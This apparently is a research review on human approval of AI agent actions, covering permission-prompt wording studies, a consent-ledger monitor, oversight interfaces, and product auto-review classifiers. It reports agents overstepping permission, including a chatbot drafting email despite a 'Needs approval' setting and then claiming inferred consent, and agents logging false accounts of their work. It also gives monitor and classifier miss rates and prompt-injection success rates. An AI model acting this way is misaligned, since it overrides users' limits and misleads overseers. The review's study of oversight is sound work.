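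The two Elbitar experiments tried to measure decision quality by asking people how informed, satisfied and in control they felt. These questions are worth asking, but feeling informed is a poor measure of how well someone decided. In the second experiment, mentioning a privacy policy made people feel better informed, although the mention gave no facts or link. People who granted a permission felt more informed than people who refused, by 1.08 points, which is over four times the effect of any wording in the table. Some of them may have just felt more comfortable after saying yes.

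For some wordings, reasoning can fill part of the gap left by the experiments. A dishonest developer can promise that no data leaves the phone just as easily as an honest one. Unless readers can check the promise, they can't use it to tell the two apart, so the extra approvals it brings must come from a shift in response bias. Readers can, in principle, check a specific purpose against what the app does. "To scan your documents" is a plausible reason for a scanner app to request the camera, but not for a torch app. Elbitar's rationales all gave reasonable purposes, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice an implausible one.

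The Google location experiment comes closest to testing judgement, because its apps differed in how much they plausibly needed the permission. Among people who allowed access, 90.7% chose precise over approximate location for a ride-sharing app, while 71.3% chose approximate for a local news app. People therefore distinguished between the two, but most also allowed a wallpaper app some access to their location, which is hard to defend. The type of app can stand in for a right answer, so the study provides some evidence about sensitivity, and its results for rationales are discouraging.

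Felt and colleagues measured understanding separately from behaviour, which is more informative than an approval rate alone. But their result doesn't show whether users became better at telling a dangerous connection from a harmless fault, such as a certificate that somebody forgot to renew. In the student study, neither the safe option nor the gamble was correct, so a difference between the framing groups shows inconsistency but not which group chose badly.

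### From a short list of permissions to open-ended actions

Phone permissions come from a short, fixed list. Elbitar's two experiments covered six and four of them, and most phone owners have seen all of these many times. "Allow access to the camera" means much the same in every app. An agent can propose any command or combination of commands, and the reviewer may be seeing it for the first time. The Luxembourg team found its clear effect with a permission whose purpose people were unsure about, and none with the one they understood. If that pattern holds more widely, wording could matter more for agents than for phones. But this is only one permission in one experiment, and the camera request, which should have puzzled people even more, showed no clear effect.

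Elbitar could test all 320 versions of the text because there were only four permissions to describe. Researchers studying agent prompts can test kinds of sentence, such as those with and without a stated consequence, but they can't assume that a result for deletions also holds for payments.

Granting a phone permission opens continuing access that the owner can later withdraw, while approving a deletion allows a single action that may be irreversible. The reminder that raised approvals in Elbitar's experiment, "You can change permissions from device settings anytime", was true of phones. Similar reassurance in a prompt for `rm -rf` would mislead the reviewer, because changing the permission afterwards would not bring back the files.

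Participants in the mock-up experiments had little to gain or lose because they were only imagining an app. Theobald reports Elbitar's own view that people under time pressure might decide differently. Someone who has asked an agent to repair a build has a reason to approve its requests, since refusing may mean doing the work by hand. But they also know what they asked for, which could help them notice a request that doesn't fit. These differences could have opposite effects, so the phone results don't show whether wording would affect that person's answer more or less than it affected the participants' answers.

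## Experiments with people approving agent actions

Unlike the phone permission experiments, a test of agent prompts can include proposals that clearly break the user's instructions and others that clearly don't. Hossain and colleagues built such a set for their study with the disguised invoice file. They report how often people approved the unsafe requests and how often they approved the legitimate ones, for each of four ways of presenting the same requests.

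### Four screens for the same request

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities, 20 for each interface. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The 960 decisions covered tasks in email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some violations, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, were "local", meaning that they were visible in the proposed call itself. Others, such as the invoice file, were "cumulative", meaning that a reviewer could recognise them only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

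The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed every earlier event in order of time. The fourth, the team's own Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them according to four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The original restriction appears first, word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
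2. Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted recorder, and the system checks again if the arguments change after the review.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement gives the combined effect of the pending action and the steps that led to it.
4. Keep every claim checkable. Each claim links to the recorded events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

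In the invoice case, the consequence statement sat directly above the buttons. It began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then stated that the proposed message would send that file to the approved auditor. It did not call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the restriction to "summary totals only".

| Interface | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Comprehension | Median time |
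|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Plus restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger with consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With a short description, participants approved more than half of the proposals that they should have refused. Each addition lowered that share but slowed decisions, and the median time more than doubled from the first interface to the third. On a workload questionnaire, where higher scores mean more demanding work, the short description scored 27.3, the log 44.3 and the ledger 43.0. The ledger therefore seems to have spared people some of the work of piecing the events together, but they still had to read the evidence.

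### Better judgement, and more refusals too

Approvals of legitimate actions fell along with approvals of unsafe ones, so part of the improvement could be due to greater caution. Signal detection theory can separate caution from a better ability to tell unsafe actions from legitimate ones. The figures below were calculated from the pooled approval rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Interface | Sensitivity | Response bias |
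|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Plus exact arguments | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Plus restriction and full log | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Ledger with consequence statement | 1.77 | −0.19 |

With the ledger, participants were better than with the log at telling unsafe proposals from legitimate ones (sensitivity), and less inclined to approve anything (bias). The change in sensitivity alone would have cut unsafe approvals from 32.5% to about 29.5% and raised legitimate approvals to about 89%. The change in bias alone would have cut unsafe approvals further, to about 27%, but lowered legitimate approvals to about 84%. On these figures, general caution accounted for the larger part of the ledger's advantage in stopping unsafe actions.

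The sensitivity figures are rough because they are calculated as if each group of 20 people were one average reviewer, and the sampling error is large. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the increase from 1.26 to 1.77 would be about −0.02 to 1.06. The fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% is much clearer than the increase in sensitivity.

### The nearest thing to a test of presentation

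Comparing the first interface with the third mostly measures the effect of giving reviewers more information, since they can't enforce a restriction they have never seen. Comparing the log with the ledger comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation, because both screens contained the same facts. The log already recorded that the agent had selected raw rows, and the ledger connected that event to the file and the file to the pending message.

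It still doesn't test wording alone, because the ledger also changed the order of the facts, highlighted the relevant events, and placed the attachment's history beside the exact pending transfer. Any of these changes could have helped, with or without the consequence statement. The statement also gave reviewers a conclusion that they had to work out for themselves from the log. Adding the statement to an otherwise unchanged prompt may not produce the full 8-point difference.

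The difference in approvals of unsafe proposals is also uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and trial order, and allowing for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For legitimate proposals, the adjusted approval rate was 1.7 points lower with the ledger, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher, so the results don't rule out a considerable increase in needless refusals. The team had not published an analysis plan beforehand and describes the results as exploratory.

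A larger study could settle the question. A standard calculation gives roughly 460 independent decisions on unsafe proposals per interface, compared with 120 here, for an 80% chance of confirming a gap of this size. At six unsafe proposals per person, that is at least 77 participants per interface. The actual number would be higher because one person's six answers tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers from six different people.

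The evidence on speed is a little firmer. The ledger cut the median decision time by 5.4 seconds compared with the log, with an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds that just excludes zero. This result applies to the particular scenarios in the study.

Half of the proposals in the experiment were violations. If violations were rarer, the ledger would stop fewer unsafe actions for each needless refusal it caused. If 20 in 1,000 proposals were unsafe and reviewers approved each kind at the same rate as in the study, moving from the log to the ledger would stop fewer than two more unsafe actions and cause about 16 more needless refusals. That could be worthwhile for payments but not for temporary files. People who rarely see a violation may also stop looking for one, so Hossain and colleagues want future studies to vary how common violations are.

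### Where a single statement wasn't enough

Participants gave fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the log, both for local violations (7 of 40 compared with 10 of 40) and for cumulative ones (22 of 80 compared with 29 of 80). The same was true in workflows of 12 steps, where a log is hardest to follow (13 of 60 compared with 20 of 60). But when the violation came from a dependency across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each interface. These groups overlap and are too small for firm conclusions, but the ledger may not have helped there because one sentence can't convey how data passed through several intermediate files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

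A consequence statement is also only as good as the software that works it out. The ledger's monitor tracks where each file came from by a cautious rule. If L(*z*) is the set of sources from which a file *z* may derive, then a new file made from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ satisfies

L(new file) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ).

The new file keeps the ancestry of everything that went into it, even if the agent didn't copy the sensitive part. This keeps sensitive origins traceable, but it can also make a harmless file look suspect. For example, a correct table of invoice totals derives from the same raw rows as the forbidden file. To distinguish the two, the monitor needs information about what the agent did with those rows as well as where the data came from.

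The monitor then returns "unknown" if the history is incomplete, "violation" if the projected effect breaks the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. In a separate test without participants, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised a false alert on 5 of 120 harmless cases. It flagged 86% of cumulative violations, but only 64% when part of the event record was missing. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own policy, the rate for cumulative violations fell to 38% and false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive data would therefore be a poor replacement for the user's restriction.

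The team also used the monitor as a gate that blocked violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. With two small open models acting as agents, attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The rates aren't directly comparable with those of the human reviewers, but they support letting software refuse actions it can establish are forbidden. The participants saw only correct consequence statements. Nobody yet knows how often reviewers would catch a false one, and the team calls for a study of this.

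### When plain wording doesn't stop overreach

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry, the people for whom plain language ought to matter most. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 were overreach, going beyond what the user had requested.

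One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions run and passed the rest, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences described in plain language: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan kept the description of each action the same in all three groups, so wording can't explain the differences between the groups.

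The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve each action and 54% for the group with the model. Almost all necessary actions went ahead in every group. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model group was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

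Overreach still passed because most rules left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions went to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 more ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table gives the approval rate at the prompt for each overreach action.

| Text of the prompt | Approved every action | Model decided first | Own rules |
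|---|---|---|---|
| "Call the airport to confirm your flight" | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| "Read your recent bank transactions" | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| "Post publicly that you're going traveling" | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| "Read your private messages" | 35% | 43% | 74% |

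The last column needs careful reading because the people most opposed to an action may have blocked it with a "never" rule and so not seen the prompt. That can't explain the whole gap. If we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, the rules group still let through 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

Yan can't say why people approved more after writing their own rules. They may have felt that their rules already covered the serious cases, or seen the prompts as an ordinary step in the task because they had chosen to receive them. People responded very differently to the same sentence depending on what came before it, with a gap of 39 points for "Read your private messages".

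Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because participants did not know which actions were coming, and in three of the categories a firm rule would have either blocked something necessary or allowed something they hadn't requested. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing necessary there, but participants could not have known this and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Some participants also changed their minds when they saw a particular case. Before the simulated day, everyone had said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. The rules group later saw 56 prompts for overreach of kinds they had answered "never" to, and approved 24 of them.

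The prompts didn't show what the user had asked for, a problem that clearer English could not have fixed. "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the user never requested insurance, so the reviewer had to remember the task and notice the difference. The ledger's first principle addresses this, and its effect on Yan's prompts would be worth testing. A line such as "You asked for a ride to the airport" above the insurance request would take very little time to read.

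Overreach in this study also need not be harmful. A traveller might be glad of the insurance, and calling the airport could help. Approving such actions may be a sensible change of plan rather than a mistake, so Yan's figures probably overstate how badly people judged. The day was fictional, nobody's money or messages were at risk, and a typical session lasted 11 minutes. Dividing the first group's average decision time by its 18 prompts gives about 8 seconds per prompt.

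Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then put later recruits only in the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. In the original sample alone, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules. In the full study, people in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those in the group that blocked the least.

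### Turning tools into plain-language consequences

For the experiment, Yan checked each action's consequence category by hand. A real product would need software to do this, just as it needs something to turn a code into a sentence. Yan therefore tested a language model that read a tool's name, description and expected inputs and assigned the tool to categories such as deleting, sending or spending.

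On 100 tools the model had not seen before, it chose exactly the same set of categories as three human annotators in 69% of cases and got the main category right in 90%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so this probably understates accuracy on ordinary ones. In a simulation that applied "never" rules to each category across 120 tools, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category. The model was confident in most of its mistakes, and sending its uncertain answers to the user reduced that figure to 11% while increasing unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

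Repeating the classification also changed the action labels for 5 of 10 difficult tools, but for none of 10 clear ones. A reviewer could therefore see "This deletes something" in one prompt and "This changes something" in a later one for the same tool. Fixed reason codes avoid this inconsistency.

### Finding errors sooner and trusting the misses more

A clearer account of an agent's work may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its actions in text and screenshots.

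In the first study, participants used the existing display and missed small errors that changed the result. One participant was ordering food and believed the agent when it logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained two. Another task was to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets. In six participants' runs, the agent couldn't find the child price and used an estimate, and only three of those participants noticed.

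The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited text explaining the answer, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. An answer counted as caught if they judged it wrong or, where that was fair, insufficiently supported. Each summary came with different tasks, so these differences are only suggestive. The participants' explanations are perhaps more useful. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible, and one wrote "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". A rationale in an authorisation prompt could mislead people in the same way, since the stated purpose can be sensible even if the command doesn't achieve it.

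For the third study, the team built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people spotted an error | 271 s | 230 s |
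| Confidence when people spotted an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, up from 35 with the original. The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original interface. The new interface did not help participants catch more errors, but it made them noticeably more confident about the ones they missed.

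These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. The green check marks on completed requirements are a likely reason for the confidence, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that they may have contributed. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a requirement as met even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. In the ledger, by contrast, the evidence came from recorded events, not from the agent's description of them.

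The studies also differ from an authorisation prompt because participants judged answers after the agent had finished. They had up to about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves, and many redid the task. A reviewer facing a pending deletion has less time and often no second source, so both the benefit and the false confidence might be larger or smaller for that reviewer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same problem among 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. The ledger study is a partial exception, because its participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy better as the interfaces became more informative. Their Brier score,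 for which 0 is perfect and always claiming 50% confidence gives 0.25, improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger.

Explanations that argue for an answer can also sway people towards the wrong one. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* describes a study of permission decisions in which people often moved towards a model's judgement after reading its reasoning, and some ended up supporting an unsafe decision. The requests were straightforward and nobody was trying to deceive the participants, which makes the result more worrying for agents that read hostile documents.

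### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to have shown one group of reviewers a bare reason code and another group a plain sentence for the same proposed agent action, and compared what each group approved. There is therefore no direct answer to the central practical question of whether using a code or a sentence changes what reviewers approve.

Several studies come close to comparing plain language with reason codes. The simplest prompt in the ledger experiment was a short description, not a code, and the next one added arguments rather than a rule. Yan put each tool's technical name behind a "more info" icon in every group and left tests of wording to future work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* asked 205 people for permission to share data with tools, and a quarter of the requests included data that the task did not need. Every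 request carried the same warning to be careful, so the study shows how people respond to different requests, but not how wording affects their responses. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people tried a new way of setting limits on an agent's tool calls, which changes both what reviewers read and what they can choose.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared detailed explanations, shorter ones and none alongside an AI's advice on whether to accept a code change. When people described their reasons, only those given detailed explanations expressed doubt about the AI's argument. Those without an explanation never mentioned the AI's advice. This fits the idea that a specific sentence gives the reader something to disagree with, but the two groups with explanations mentioned the advice only 20 times in total. Accepting a code change is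 also a different decision from letting a command run.

A direct test would have to keep format apart from content. For the invented deletion, four texts would be enough.

| Content | As a code | As a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | `FS-DELETE-OUTSIDE-WORKSPACE` | "This deletes something outside the workspace." |
| The consequence | `DELETE-SHARED-CACHE` | "This deletes a cache shared with other projects." |

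Comparing the columns would show the effect of format, and comparing the rows would show the effect of content. The experimenters would also have to keep the rest of the screen the same and include safe deletions that trigger the same text as unsafe ones.

Such a test would need about 1,300 independent decisions on unsafe actions per group to detect, with 80% power, a drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 27.5%. The reviewers would also need some practice, because showing them each code only once would favour sentences. A fairer experiment would test the same reviewers again after a few weeks of regular use, when they would be familiar with the codes and might find the sentences easy to skip.

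Even then, the results would come from people who knew someone was studying their decisions. A sentence in a prompt can improve a decision only if the reviewer reads it. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

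## What products show and how people answer

Reviewers can read only what a product displays, and for most requests that is the command and little else. Wang and colleagues compared production agents as of April 2026, using vendors' documentation, engineering posts and incident reports. They describe six kinds of prompt:

- almost no information, such as "Allow this action?" (ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus)
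- the raw command or call (Claude Code, for shell commands)
- the command with an explanation of the risk (Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, when it asks for wider access)
- a diff, which marks the lines a file would gain and lose (Claude Code, for file edits)
- an outline of the planned work (the coding agent Devin)
- a summary that opens to reveal more detail (GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and Cursor under an administrator's policy)

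None of these is a bare reason code, though the explanation of risk and Cursor's "Not in allowlist" line come closest. In practice, most products must choose between showing the command alone and adding a sentence to it. Wang and colleagues also found that diffs and plans, the most informative formats, accompany the less common kinds of request. Shell commands, which produce most prompts, usually appear as a single line of raw text.

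### Three coding agents in 2026

The table compares three products in the spring of 2026. Most of it comes from Wang and colleagues. Claude Code's default at the time comes from Anthropic's March launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Michael and Roesner tried Codex in late May and early June, and Salerno and colleagues mention Codex's longer-lasting approvals.

| | Claude Code (March–April) | Codex (April–June) | Cursor (April) |
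|---|---|---|---|
| When it asked by default | Before every file write and shell command | When an action would cross the sandbox boundary | Before shell commands, but not file edits |
| What the reviewer saw | The raw command, or a diff for an edit | A request for a specific extension of access | Under an administrator's policy, a summary with detail on demand |
| How to get fewer prompts | "Always allow", or a mode that skips permission checks | Approval for a whole session, or automatic review | Auto-Run mode |

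Because the three products stop for different reasons, an approval rate from one is weak evidence about the others. Codex users, for example, should see fewer routine requests than Claude Code users did, since Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without asking.

The Claude Code column is out of date for many users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier (a language model that allows or blocks each action) replaces most prompts. At the time of the announcement, enterprise customers and developers using the API still had to turn it on.

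*User authorized actions* (2025), from Amazon's Cloudscape Design System, recommends that a prompt describe the change, its possible consequences, the exact resources affected and whether the user can reverse it. The button should name the action, and serious or irreversible actions should require a second confirmation. In one example, an assistant asks to add cost-tracking labels to a server. Its message identifies the server, explains the purpose and adds "This can be easily reversed."

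In another, less complete example, the assistant offers to delete a storage container and everything in it, but doesn't mention how many files it holds or whether anyone could recover them. A later confirmation would have to supply both facts. Amazon's advice is sensible, but the company cites no test of whether it improves people's decisions.

### Clear labels that were wrong

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents: Codex, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, the Claude chatbot and Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork. They granted a few permissions, assigned tasks and then tried to withdraw the permissions. They found that some settings and warnings were easy to understand but inaccurate.

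The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt.

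Claude Cowork asked before deleting files in a folder, and its prompt warned users how long the permission would last. Contrary to the warning, the original task kept the permission after the user started a new one. Anyone who reopened the original task could still let the agent delete files, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission within the app. Clearer wording would only make such a false warning easier to understand.

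ChatGPT's chat mode asked for permission every time, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let software review file edits while still making the decisions about email themselves. These products change often, so some of this behaviour may have changed.

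### Approval rates and ways around the prompt

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from around the mode's launch in March 2026, gives 93%, and the August announcement gives 97%. Neither post specifies the number of prompts, the period or the mix of users, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. The prompts may have covered different commands, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad ones.

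According to Anthropic, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that Claude Code users will say no, but it doesn't show that they reject more plans because plans are written in plain language. A plan arrives before the work begins and covers the whole task, so rejecting it may just mean "do this differently". People probably also see far fewer plans than commands.

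Many users arrange to see fewer prompts or none. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Among users, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

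People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports the 20% figure.

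Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects growing trust. But Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so Anthropic cautions that some users may have changed a setting that had never suited them. Automatic approval isn't a direct measure of inattention, because someone who turns off prompts may still be watching the agent and ready to interrupt it.

### Harmless requests, inattention or both

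Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Let *s* be the share of requests that are unsafe, *L* the legitimate approval rate and *U* the unsafe approval rate. The overall approval rate is

A = (1 − s) × L + s × U.

When *s* is small, *U* has almost no effect on *A*. The table shows two invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe.

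| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests approved | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe requests approved | 10% | 86% |
| All requests approved | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Unsafe actions that run | 1 | about 9 |

A company that looked only at the overall rate couldn't tell these two people apart. Some evidence suggests that most real requests are harmless. The newsletter Latent Space reports that only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible. But that figure doesn't measure safety, because even a harmless email can't be unsent, and a reversible change can still cause trouble before anyone notices it. The study also included tool calls that people didn't have to approve.

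To measure inattention, researchers need requests they know to be dangerous. For a study described in the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

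About 17% of people refused the dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated message, would produce this pattern. However, the announcement doesn't explain what determined when the command appeared. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall may be due to differences between people rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

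The testers had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than people working on real projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. The announcement doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, so their sensitivity can't be calculated. Even so, 86% of them approved a plainly dangerous command, so harmless requests alone are unlikely to fully explain the 97% approval rate in ordinary use. The most likely explanation is that most requests are harmless and people have stopped checking for the few that aren't.

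### What practitioners say about their own reading

The survey by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives a more flattering picture. The 107 practitioners who answered its permission questions could choose more than one description of how they handle requests.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
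| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at writing, deletion or extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Someone can read every request carefully and still approve 97% of them, so these answers don't directly contradict the usage figures. The tester experiment is a better comparison. If nearly half of reviewers read carefully and the dangerous command was as obvious as Anthropic claims, far more than 13.6% should have refused it.

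Part of the gap may come from comparing different people. Salerno and colleagues surveyed volunteers about their own work with a range of products, whereas the testers were doing paid tasks on code that wasn't theirs. People also tend to overrate their own diligence. The survey answers may reflect this, since 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

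Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% who admit to becoming less careful is probably an underestimate, and their interviews suggest how it happens. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but then noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". The same person found individual permission messages easy to understand. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

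About three-quarters of the survey's respondents also said they look harder at riskier kinds of request. If they do, a prompt could help by making those requests look different from the rest. A raw `rm -rf` looks much like any other line of shell code to a reviewer who is skimming.

Product teams sometimes use past approvals to predict what a user will want to allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a stable preference. If a user had stopped reading the prompts, a system trained on their clicks would learn to approve the requests they had overlooked.

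### The case for asking less often

If people approve almost everything, a sceptic can reasonably argue that designers should focus on removing prompts rather than rewriting them. A sandbox lets an agent run many commands without asking because it limits the damage they can do. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would turn 50 prompts into 8 and save a reviewer more effort than any change of wording could.

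Automatic review handles some actions that a sandbox can't contain. In auto mode, file searches and edits inside the project run without review, as do commands that the user's narrower rules allow. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders only the actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

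| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The sample had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true share that gets through could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier still blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Even with the best interface in the previous section, reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe proposals.

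Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to classify sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% were classified as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky.

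Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against hidden instructions in the material they read. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this was probably mostly due to the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. The effect of automatic review is clearer in the Codex results. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which might perform differently.

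Anthropic published most of these figures to justify a change to its own product, and outside researchers have not yet repeated the tester study. But modest flaws in the study are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. For routine shell commands, the sceptics are probably right that showing fewer prompts will prevent more harm than wording them better.

### The requests that still reach a person

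Wang and colleagues argue that human judgement remains necessary because sometimes only the user has the information needed for a decision. If a request fits two similar jobs, for example, even a better model can't work out which one the user meant to cancel. The argument is convincing and applies however capable models are.

Their argument from industry practice has held up less well. They point out that all 21 products in their survey kept people involved in security decisions and that none relied on a language model alone. Four months later, Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer for many of its customers.

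They also cite browser warnings in reply to the complaint that human approval can't scale. Those warnings improved after researchers simplified the language, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic. The example partly supports the sceptics, because Felt and colleagues attributed the safer behaviour to the new warning's design rather than to better understanding.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and goes back to asking the user. Claude may also ask for permission after a single block, although it usually finds another way to do the task. Requests that reach the user this way are much more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones.

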